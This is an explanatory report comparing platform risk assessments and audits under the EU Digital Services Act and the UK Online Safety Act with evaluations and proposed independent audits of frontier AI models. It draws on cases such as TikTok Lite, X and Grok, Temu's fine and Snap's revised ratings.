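# Platform risk assessments and audits compared with evaluations of frontier AI models

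## Platform audits and AI model evaluations: the background

Platform audits and AI model evaluations both check the risks that technology companies create. In a platform audit, an outside firm checks each year whether a very large online service, such as a social network or a search engine, meets its duties under European Union law. A model evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Leading AI developers test their own models this way and rely partly on the results when deciding whether to release them. The two practices developed separately, under different laws and among different specialists. They began to overlap in 2026, when lawmakers and AI companies turned to outside auditors for advanced models and the EU brought ChatGPT under its rules for the largest platforms.

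### The companies and the harms

The main platform law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online services in the EU. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users there, which is a tenth of the population according to the Council of the EU text of the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services subject to these duties. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 designated platforms and search engines in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Britain's Online Safety Act (OSA), enforced by the regulator Ofcom, requires services to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. It covers much smaller firms than the DSA's strictest duties do, and Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, cite a government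 estimate that it covers 25,000 firms.

The harms at issue range from illegal goods and hate speech to damage to elections and children's health. They arise among users of a service that is already running, and on a large service even a rare harm produces many cases. If a harm affects one user in ten thousand each month, it affects 4,500 people a month on a service with 45 million users. The company has complaints, removal records and viewing data about these cases, and outsiders can see some of the same material by opening the app. The cases can be counted and compared, but their causes are harder to establish. A teenager's depression, for example, may be due partly to a recommendation system and partly to school, and no log shows how much each contributed.

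Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, also pose risks through what they make possible. According to a summary by the research centre CSET, the EU's code of practice for developers of these models names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A model could be capable of guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen even if nobody has ever successfully used it that way, so there may be no complaints to study before a disaster. Assessors therefore have to use the model's behaviour in tests to judge what somebody might do with it in the world. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can arise from a model that the company never deploys externally, and calls for auditors to look at internal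 use and protection against theft as well as public products.

The two kinds of company overlap. AI developers also run services with very large audiences. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million EU users. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks an AI audit should cover. Like other platform harms, these have victims and leave records.

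### The parts of an audit

An audit is an independent party's check of a company against stated criteria, using evidence and ending in a conclusion. A fire-safety inspection of a hotel has all the parts:

- **Subject:** the building, including the kitchen and the basement.
- **Criteria:** the fire code, which fixes such things as the width of exits and the spacing of alarms.
- **Evidence:** service records for the extinguishers, and what the inspector finds by setting off an alarm and pushing on the exit doors.
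- **Conclusion:** the hotel complies, complies with remarks, or does not comply. If the basement was locked, the inspector reaches no conclusion about the basement.
- **Follow-up:** a list of repairs, a deadline and a second visit.

An inspection can fail at any one of these points even if the others are sound. An inspector may carefully apply a weak code, or may have a good code but only read the logbook without checking the doors. Critics call the second kind a checkbox audit, meaning one that confirms that documents and procedures exist without testing whether they reduce harm.

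DSA audits follow the same pattern. The subject is a designated platform's compliance, and the criteria are its legal obligations and any commitments it has made under codes of conduct. The platform must provide evidence by giving the auditor access to relevant data and premises and by answering questions. The auditor's conclusion, called an audit opinion, is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not reach a conclusion, the report must explain why. The platform then reports how it has dealt with the auditor's recommendations.

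For AI developers, this kind of auditing is still partly a proposal. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. A hotel's fire code rests on a long record of fires, but the standards for an AI developer include policies it wrote itself, as well as regulation and industry practice. One such policy is its published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards required at each level.

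### Who reviews what

An audit is one of several kinds of review that writers often confuse. Terzis and colleagues complain that people use "risk assessment", "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, so nobody can tell who is responsible for what. They treat the platforms' risk assessments as a form of internal audit. Here, "audit" means only a check by an outsider.

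A risk assessment is a company's own written account of the harms its service or model could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what it does about them. The company knows its system better than any outsider does, but it also has a stronger reason to call it safe. Readers can learn from the document what the company knew and how it judged the danger, but not whether that judgement was right, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn against letting companies check "their own homework".

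An audit can establish, as far as the evidence allows, whether the company met the criteria. It reveals little about dangers the criteria leave out, so a platform may meet every criterion and still harm people.

A model evaluation tests an AI model separately from the setting in which it is used. The developer, a contractor or a government institute may run the test. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model has the capability, but failing may mean only that the testers did not find the prompt, tools or further training needed to bring it out. The effort to find them is called elicitation. Even a reliable result does not show whether the company's other safeguards work. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluations as a range of methods within a multi-step risk assessment. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake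 of judging a whole company's risk from one component examined alone. An evaluation can provide strong evidence for an audit, but it is not itself an audit.

A regulator's investigation differs from all of these because the regulator exercises public power. Under the DSA, the Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding and then take a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The company can avoid the fine by offering binding commitments before that decision. An investigation can establish a breach of the law, subject to appeal in the courts. The Commission chooses which suspicions to pursue, while audits take place every year regardless of suspicion.

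### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

EU law uses the phrase "systemic risk" for both kinds of company. The DSA requires designated platforms to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service" or from its use, and lists four categories of harm, but it does not define the term. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines it on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other firms build on the model.

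| | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk arises | The design, functioning or use of a very large service | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What brings a company into scope | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or a Commission finding of equivalent capabilities or impact |
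| How harm spreads | Among the service's own users and into public life | Through direct use and through other firms' products |
| A typical case | Illegal content spreading through accounts with a wide reach | Expert help with a biological weapon |

"Systemic risk" has a third meaning in banking, the danger that one failing institution drags down others connected to it. Amazon relied on that meaning when it challenged its designation, arguing that online marketplaces do not form an interconnected system and so cannot pose systemic risks. The EU's General Court rejected the argument on 19 November 2025. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, the judges took "systemic" to refer to the scale of the effects, which must be able to reach a significant part of the EU's population. Amazon has appealed, so this interpretation is not final.

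How much the DSA and the AI Act differ is disputed. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, grants that a model with few customers can pose systemic risk, which the DSA's user threshold rules out for a platform, but finds the two notions of systemic risk close in substance because both concern large-scale harm to much the same interests. *Recital 110* of the AI Act supports this view, since it lists the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content alongside major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. The Act's preamble also provides that where a designated platform has a model built into it, compliance with the DSA's risk duties counts as presumptive compliance with the AI Act's, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

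Palumbo's case is persuasive about the harms, but the shared term still misleads auditors because it suggests that the same evidence would be enough for both platforms and AI models. A user count is a reasonable first indication of how widely a platform could cause harm. It is much less useful for a model that can help build a weapon, since one capable user may be enough. A company could document its content moderation thoroughly and satisfy a DSA auditor without learning anything about what information its model can provide on nerve agents.

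### From the first designations to AI audits

The European Commission designated the first very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 25 April 2023. Their first risk assessments and audit reports were published only at the end of November 2024, the date given beforehand in the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024). TikTok, Amazon and Meta were among the companies that published, and a second round was due about a year later (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). In Britain, the Online Safety Act required services to complete their first illegal-content risk assessments by March 2025 and their first children's risk assessments by July. Unlike the DSA, it does not require an annual external audit.

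Before 2026, AI developers gave some outside assessors access, but on their own terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that granted more access did so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms were rarely public. They also had substantial influence over the timing and scope of the assessments and the publication of the results.

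By July, Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that required frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so its owner, OpenAI, must meet the DSA's duties on risk assessment and audit from January 2027. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

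Platforms therefore have a published record of mandatory audits, while AI developers have new duties and promises. The campaign group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. Platform audits are a closer precedent, because they also required judging the social effects of fast-changing software run by companies that know far more about it than the auditors do. There are also grounds for doubt, since Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

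Some auditing practices may carry over from platforms to AI developers more easily than others. A rule against auditors selling other services to the companies they audit may work the same way in both industries, because it concerns money and loyalty. Sampling user complaints works only where users have already been harmed. Practices such as choosing criteria and wording a verdict are harder to assess, because AI auditors might follow the same procedures without producing results that show outsiders whether the danger is under control.

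## How large platforms assess their own risks under EU law

Under the DSA, a designated platform reviews its own risks before any outsider does. Article 34 requires it to assess the systemic risks of its service, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two articles as shifting scrutiny from the content on a platform to the systems that distribute it.

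### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The company starts from four categories of risk that the law fixes in advance:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech and the sale of prohibited or dangerous goods;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as free expression, privacy, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
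- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The last three categories cover foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a platform must assess a risk even if no one has been harmed yet.

For each risk, the company must then examine how five parts of its service contribute: its recommender systems (which choose what each user sees) and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and conditions and their enforcement, its systems for selecting and showing advertising, and its data practices. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. For videos that promote extreme dieting, a platform would have to ask whether its recommender system shows more of them to a teenager who has watched one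 to the end, whether its moderators recognise them in Polish, and whether advertisers can target the same teenager with slimming products.

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It lists eleven kinds of measures, including interface changes, age verification and labels on deepfakes, and largely lets the company choose among them. The company must also consider how these measures could harm fundamental rights. For example, a filter that removes terrorist videos may also remove news reports about terrorism.

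A platform repeats the risk assessment at least once a year. It sends the report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established, and later publishes a version of it. The DSA also requires an extra assessment before the company launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The DSA does not define that term, so the company initially decides whether an extra assessment is required.

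### A launch without an assessment

TikTok Lite became the first prominent case about that extra assessment. TikTok launched this slimmed-down version of its main app in France and Spain in spring 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings, suspecting that the company had released the rewards programme without first assessing its addictive effects, particularly on children.

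TikTok suspended the programme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission therefore never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law. The case still shows why the duty is useful. A regulator can ask for a document and see within a day whether the company has it, while proving that a rewards scheme makes children addicted could take years of research.

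The Commission is now applying the same duty to an AI product. It is investigating whether the social network X carried out and submitted an extra risk assessment before adding functions of the chatbot Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*).

### How a platform scores a risk

The DSA prescribes no scoring method. X (2025) divides the four legal categories into 13 separate assessments and uses a calculation that resembles risk scoring in other industries. It has three steps:

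1. X estimates the *inherent risk*, meaning the danger if the company did nothing about it. This combines probability with severity. Severity in turn combines scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable people), scale (how many EU users it reaches) and remediability (whether anyone can undo it).
2. X grades the strength of its controls, looking at whether they operate, how effective and proactive they are, and how the company improves them.
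3. X multiplies the inherent-risk score by the control-strength score to obtain the *residual risk*, the danger that remains. A critical or high residual risk goes into Tier 1, a medium one into Tier 2, and a low or negligible one into Tier 3, the lowest priority for further work.

In its entry on child sexual abuse material, X rates the probability between "likely" and "almost certain". It rates the scope as very high because of the physical and psychological damage to children, and it considers the harm impossible to remedy. It rates the scale as only moderate because users report this material less often than other violations. Together, these ratings give high severity and high inherent risk. The controls it lists are comparing uploads with databases of known abuse images, blocking certain search terms, suspending offenders and reporting accounts to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such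 cases. X grades these controls as "managed", meaning well defined, repeatable and regularly checked. After accounting for them, it rates the residual risk as low and places child sexual abuse material in Tier 3.

Other entries in the same report show how much the control grade matters. "Managed" is a better grade than "defined".

| Risk | Inherent risk | Control strength | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
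| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence | High | Defined | Medium |
| Public health and well-being | Medium | Defined | Low |
| Copyright infringement | Low | Defined | Low |

X gives child abuse material and gender-based violence the same inherent risk rating but different final ratings, because it grades its controls for gender-based violence lower. X says it has no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, so it relies on someone to report the images.

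Each step of the assessment involves judgement. X estimates probability from its own enforcement actions, which cover only the abuse it caught, so a platform that searched less would find less. It estimates scale from user reports, which it concedes are an imperfect measure. They are especially weak for child abuse material, because people who seek it out have no reason to report it. The control grade rests mostly on descriptions of procedures. X redacts the numbers of suspended accounts and removed posts from the public version, and gives no estimate of how much material gets past its controls. Outsiders can follow the calculation that lowers the risk from "high" to "low", but without these figures they cannot check the control grade it depends on.

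The company also decides what to assess. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that the people appeared undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced by then assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it. X's 2025 assessment described the service as it stood around 30 June, before the scandal, so it could not have reported these images, but X could have assessed what people might use a chatbot built into a social network to make.

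### What reviewers found over successive rounds

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed the assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. It concentrated on fundamental rights. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) identifies five gaps:

1. The companies list their risk categories and criteria without explaining how they reached each rating. TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium" but did not say which rights were most affected, or how.
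2. They examine only some rights, and pay little attention to the harm their own safety measures may do. None meaningfully assessed the effect of its systems on privacy.
3. They offer little evidence for their claims. TikTok gave the number of items it had removed proactively, but not the amount of illegal content it had missed.
4. They name the groups they consulted without reporting what those groups told them or what changed as a result.
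5. They neglect differences between EU countries and languages. X had no moderator at all for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

ECNL saw clearer structure in the second and third rounds but no meaningful improvement in content. Four of the five platforms now have a section on fundamental rights. ECNL read the public versions of the reports and measured them against its own recommendations, which ask for more than the law spells out. But its first and third criticisms are easy to confirm in X's entry on child abuse material.

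In one of ECNL's examples, users challenged 483,750 of YouTube's moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 43% of the items that users complained about, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. The high reversal rates do not outright contradict that accuracy figure, because users mostly appeal decisions they believe are wrong, so appeals are a poor sample of all decisions. But the gap needs explaining, and ECNL found no explanation in either company's risk assessment.

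X drew the opposite conclusion from equally limited data. Users appealed about 2% of the labels X had used to restrict the reach of posts, and X reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. From this, X inferred that about 99% of the labels were correct. But for every 10,000 labels, X reviewed about 200 on appeal and reversed two, and the other 9,800 were not checked this way.

Companies sometimes have better data than they publish. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents released in US lawsuits. Both companies had presented parental controls, screen-time tools and similar features to EU regulators as important protections for minors, without disclosing how many people used them. The documents show that 1.5% of TikTok users had switched on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025, and that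 0.15% of minors were enrolled in Facebook's parental supervision tools as of March 2025. Tools that so few people use cannot reduce a risk much, however well they work. The documents are stronger evidence than ECNL's, because they show that the companies could have reported the figures and did not.

### The European Board's two reports

The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA alongside the Commission. Each year it must publish a report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. Its first report, published on 18 November 2025, mainly collected what the companies and outside groups had already written. It covered risks ranging from terrorist content to counterfeit goods, and gave particular attention to recommender systems that may promote harmful material because it keeps people engaged.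 Scott noted that more than two years after the DSA took effect, regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems.

For the second report, published on 1 July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) used the public assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, together with audit reports, commissioned studies and submissions from national authorities and civil society. The report also included risks that the companies had missed, if several independent experts had corroborated them. Protection of minors became a prominent topic, and the Board discussed AI chatbots and AI-generated sexual deepfakes as factors that increase the risks to children.

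The Board's two reports name no best practices, although the law requires them to. The Board lists what companies do, from hash matching to switching off autoplay for minors, and warns readers not to treat any of it as "best" or even "good" practice. It adds that nothing in the second report is guidance on compliance or an evaluation of any company. The Board also describes risks without tracking which had resulted in harm. Platforms can therefore learn from the reports what their competitors have tried, but not which measures worked.

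### Assessments that the Commission rejected

The Commission's fines further clarify what an adequate assessment must contain. On 28 May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. This was the largest DSA fine up to then, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026).

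The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace. It also seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods, and it did not properly examine how its recommender systems and paid influencer promotions could spread those goods. To establish the second fault, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or parts that could choke a child.

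In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, this time for failing both to assess and to reduce the risks from illegal products. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026), the assessment's faults concerned inadequate staffing, the effect of the recommender and advertising systems, and flawed measurement.

In both cases the Commission treated a poor risk assessment as a breach in itself. Investigators could have told that Temu's assessment was vague by reading it, but they needed the test purchases to show that it was wrong.

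### The 2026 round

Companies began publishing their 2026 assessments late in the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found two main changes in those already available.

The first concerns children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Meta says it has "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat has added two risks to its list, children under 13 getting access to the app and criminals using it to recruit minors. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected this defence. These are still the companies' own accounts, but readers can now compare them against a common text, which was hardly possible before.

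Generative AI accounts for the other change. In 2025 most companies treated it as an emerging threat. A year later it appears throughout their assessments:

- Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.
- AliExpress reported that AI makes fake reviews harder to tell from real ones.
- TikTok counted 75.7 million videos that it had labelled as AI-generated in the year to 31 March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos it failed to label, the figure measures activity more than success.

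X conceded that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" easier to produce. But Scott and Jahangir report that it treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere and then posted on X. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over sexual images made on its platform with its own chatbot, Grok. X's framing makes detecting and removing images seem like the relevant safeguards, but X can also prevent Grok from producing them by changing what the chatbot will do.

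### The platforms' case

Companies complain that regulators punish them for failing to meet a standard nobody has defined, and there is support for this outside the industry. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) says the reports lack uniformity because the Commission has not issued formal guidance. For instance, according to Bernard's *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024), Meta sorted its first published assessment into eight risk areas and 19 "problem areas", whereas X uses 13 assessments. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) find that the law does not specify how to assess risks to fundamental rights, which rights to put first or which indicators to use. They propose a decision tree that takes an assessor through each part of a platform, the people it affects, the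 right at stake and whether the interference is justified. So far they have tested it in expert workshops with invented users, not on a platform's own data.

There is also no agreement on how much safety is enough. X argues that it may be impossible to reduce residual risk to a negligible level without unnecessarily restricting the service and infringing users' rights. AliExpress reportedly plans to appeal its fine, arguing that it is disproportionate and doesn't account for improvements the company had already made (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026).

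The platforms' complaint about missing guidance is reasonable for questions such as how to weigh free expression against harassment. ECNL, one of the platforms' critics, also wants the Commission to specify what data companies must disclose, and the response to the guidelines on minors suggests that companies use a common standard when they have one. The lack of guidance is a weaker defence for Temu, because it didn't need an official definition to know that a risk assessment of its own marketplace should use evidence from that marketplace.

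The DSA allows companies to remove confidential information from the published version, along with details that would weaken security or harm users, as long as regulators receive the full text. It can be hard to judge whether a redaction is justified. A precise account of how X detects child abuse material would help offenders avoid detection, but X also redacted the total number of suspended accounts, and the same argument does not obviously apply to that figure.

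The Commission refused a request for X's 2023 assessment, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential as a class. The European Ombudsman disagreed and recommended that the Commission examine the report with a view to granting the widest possible access. The Commission did not do so, and the Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration.

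### What AI developers could copy

Fixed risk categories would be the easiest part of the DSA's approach for AI developers to adopt, and the EU's code of practice already gives them four. The DSA also lists design factors to examine under each risk. For an AI model, such a list might include its dangerous capabilities, the tools it can operate, who has access to it, the safeguards on its answers and its protection against theft. Mandatory categories make it harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing subject. For example, X had to write an entry on gender-based violence, where it admitted that it did not proactively look for non-consensual nudity.

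Yearly publication would also help, because outsiders can see what has changed. Without three rounds of reports from the same companies, ECNL could not have shown that the platforms' reports had become tidier but no more informative. But a yearly report alone would be too slow for AI. The platforms' first assessments became public more than a year after the companies completed them, and an AI developer may replace its leading model more than once in that time.

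AI developers would therefore also need something like the DSA's pre-launch assessment, but with a clearer trigger than "critical impact". A rule could name the events that require a new assessment, such as releasing a more capable model, connecting a model to new tools or using it inside the company. The rule should also prevent developers from leaving a product out of their assessments, as X did with Grok.

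The scoring method is the part least worth copying for AI developers. X can at least start from user reports and enforcement figures, although these are weak evidence. An AI developer may have no such records for the most serious dangers, so its probability estimate would be an expert guess informed by tests. If it then multiplied that guess by a grade it gave its own safeguards, it could rate a catastrophic danger as a "low" residual risk without any new evidence. A developer would tell readers more by publishing the test results behind each rating, the failures it found in its safeguards and the result that would have led it to delay a release.

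## How the UK regulator reviews platforms' risk assessments

Companies covered by Britain's Online Safety Act (OSA) also have to assess their own risks. The regulator, Ofcom, demands some companies' written records and reads them itself. No private auditor checks the companies' work each year.

### What companies have to write down

The Act applies to search services and to services where people can see what other users post or send. Each company must assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on its service. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks from content that is harmful to them, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". The company must keep a clear written record of its method and findings, as Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor if services are meeting their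 children’s risk assessment* (2025) explains.

The company gives each kind of content a risk level, from high to negligible. According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc's compliance assurances* (2026), the level for illegal content should reflect how likely the content is to appear on the service and how likely someone is to use the service to commit or facilitate an offence. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend more safety measures for riskier services, so a company that rates its grooming risk as low can avoid measures that a high rating would bring. This gives it a financial reason to choose the lower rating.

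Companies should review these assessments every year and must revise them before a significant change to a service. They don't have to send them to anyone unless Ofcom formally asks, whereas designated platforms under the DSA must submit theirs every year.

The public cannot read the UK records either. In January 2026 someone asked Ofcom what Meta's children's risk assessments said about privacy settings for WhatsApp groups. Ofcom refused to disclose this (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026) because the Communications Act 2003 forbids it to share what it learns about a business through its regulatory work unless the business consents or a legal exception applies. This exemption from freedom of information law is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Civil society groups therefore cannot compare successive UK assessments as ECNL did with the EU ones.

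### Ofcom's powers and how it has used them

| Power | What it allows | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Formal information request | Ofcom can demand records and data, and the company must answer accurately, completely and on time | Routine, including 104 risk assessment records in 2025 |
| Audit by a "skilled person" | Ofcom can make a company undergo an audit by an independent expert | Still under consideration in May 2026 |
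| Remote inspection notice | Ofcom can watch moderation systems, algorithms and age checks working in real time | Still under consideration in May 2026 |
| Fine | Up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue | 31 fines against 11 providers by October 2026 |

Ofcom's power to demand information has survived a court challenge. In February 2026 it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The companies challenged the notices in the High Court and lost on 30 October. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls the case the first legal test of this power. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the companies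 lost because they had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. The ruling matters for risk assessments because the published EU reports lack figures on how many users saw harmful content, though it came about eight months after the notices.

Ofcom has been slower to verify companies' answers independently. In May 2026 it said it was "exploring" skilled-person audits and remote inspections to check what services tell it about their systems, and it promised an update in July (Ofcom, 2026). Unlike DSA audits, skilled-person audits would cover only the companies and questions the regulator chose, and most companies would never have one.

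Fines have brought in little money so far. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed over £7 million in fines. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 in total, less than 2% of the amount owed. Much of the early enforcement concerned small overseas services, from which fines are hard to collect, and Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. Ofcom can also ask a court to disrupt a service's business in the UK, but only while the service is still breaking the law, so an unpaid fine is not sufficient grounds.

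### The first-year review

Ofcom requested and received 104 risk assessment records in 2025, totalling more than 10,000 pages. They came from a small sample of the firms the law covers, although Ofcom included both large and small services. Ofcom's review, *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), appeared on 4 December and reported "notable issues" in how companies assessed risks and kept records. According to Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, Ofcom had substantive concerns about the approach of 11 providers and asked five to reconsider their risk levels. All 11 sent in revised assessments or further information.

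The review named five areas for improvement. The first was to assess all kinds of illegal and harmful content. Snapchat's assessment did not appear to give a risk level for every kind of illegal content that the Act treats as a priority. Leaving out a rating can be as harmful as getting it wrong, because the company may never consider what measures that risk requires.

Ofcom also wanted better analysis of how a service's features contribute to harm. Several providers with recommender systems had not explained how they reduce the risk of cumulative exposure, the effect of seeing harmful posts repeatedly. One sad video may not harm a teenager, but a feed that shows fifty a day might, and a company that looks only at individual posts would miss that risk.

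On safeguards, Ofcom asked companies to "demonstrate confidence in controls". For example, a company that lowers a risk rating because it has a filter should be able to show that the filter works. X did not show this in its published DSA entry on child abuse material.

Ofcom demanded relevant evidence above all for low ratings. Wiggin's *What can we learn*, a law firm's summary of the review, lists as its first lesson that companies must robustly explain and evidence any rating of "low" or "negligible". Some had relied on weak justifications. Where the evidence is inconclusive, Ofcom expects companies to take a precautionary approach, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. For example, if a messaging app receives few reports of grooming, the reason may be that few groomers use it or that children don't know how to report them. The company cannot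 tell which from the number alone, so under Ofcom's approach it should not treat the low number as proof of low risk.

The final area was governance. The record should name the person responsible for the assessment, but Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* notes that 69 of the 104 did not. This is the easiest fault to find and fix, but it may not be trivial, because without a named person, no one in particular has to defend a rating to the regulator.

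Ofcom presented the review as a guide for companies, with examples of both good practice and failings. In this respect, it offers companies more help than the European Board's reports do.

### How Ofcom got Snapchat to change its ratings

The best-documented case of a company redoing its assessment is that of Snap, which owns Snapchat. Snap sent a revised version after Ofcom questioned the first, but Ofcom found that the changes did not address its concerns. Besides the missing ratings, Ofcom suspected that some of the risk levels understated how likely illegal content or offences were on the service.

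Ofcom then told Snap that it was considering enforcement action. Snap's senior management promised a full review, and Ofcom offered "compliance remediation", which gives a company a short last chance to fix a problem before a formal investigation. Snap reassessed the risk levels for all the harms it had identified and submitted the new record on 1 December 2025. On 15 January 2026 Ofcom closed the case, citing "significant and meaningful change".

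The process produced a new assessment without a fine or a court case. Ofcom later said in *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) that the improved assessment would oblige Snapchat to introduce a broad range of safety measures. In May Snap also agreed to adopt all the anti-grooming measures in Ofcom's code on illegal content, including default settings that stop adult strangers from contacting children. Ofcom attributed that agreement to public demands it had made in March, so the new assessment does not account for all of these changes.

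When Ofcom closed the case, it explicitly took no view on whether the revised assessment complied with the Act, and it did not publish the old or new ratings. Snap's competitors know that Ofcom objected and later stopped objecting, but they cannot tell what standard it applied.

### The dispute over suicide and self-harm ratings

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen suicide and self-harm material online, made the sharpest criticism of the first-year review. *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) used Ofcom's own counts to show that, across 34 children's risk assessments, no platform rated itself high-risk for suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content. The vast majority rated their risk from suicide and self-harm material as low. Only one of 69 illegal-content assessments rated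 the risk of the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide as high. One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

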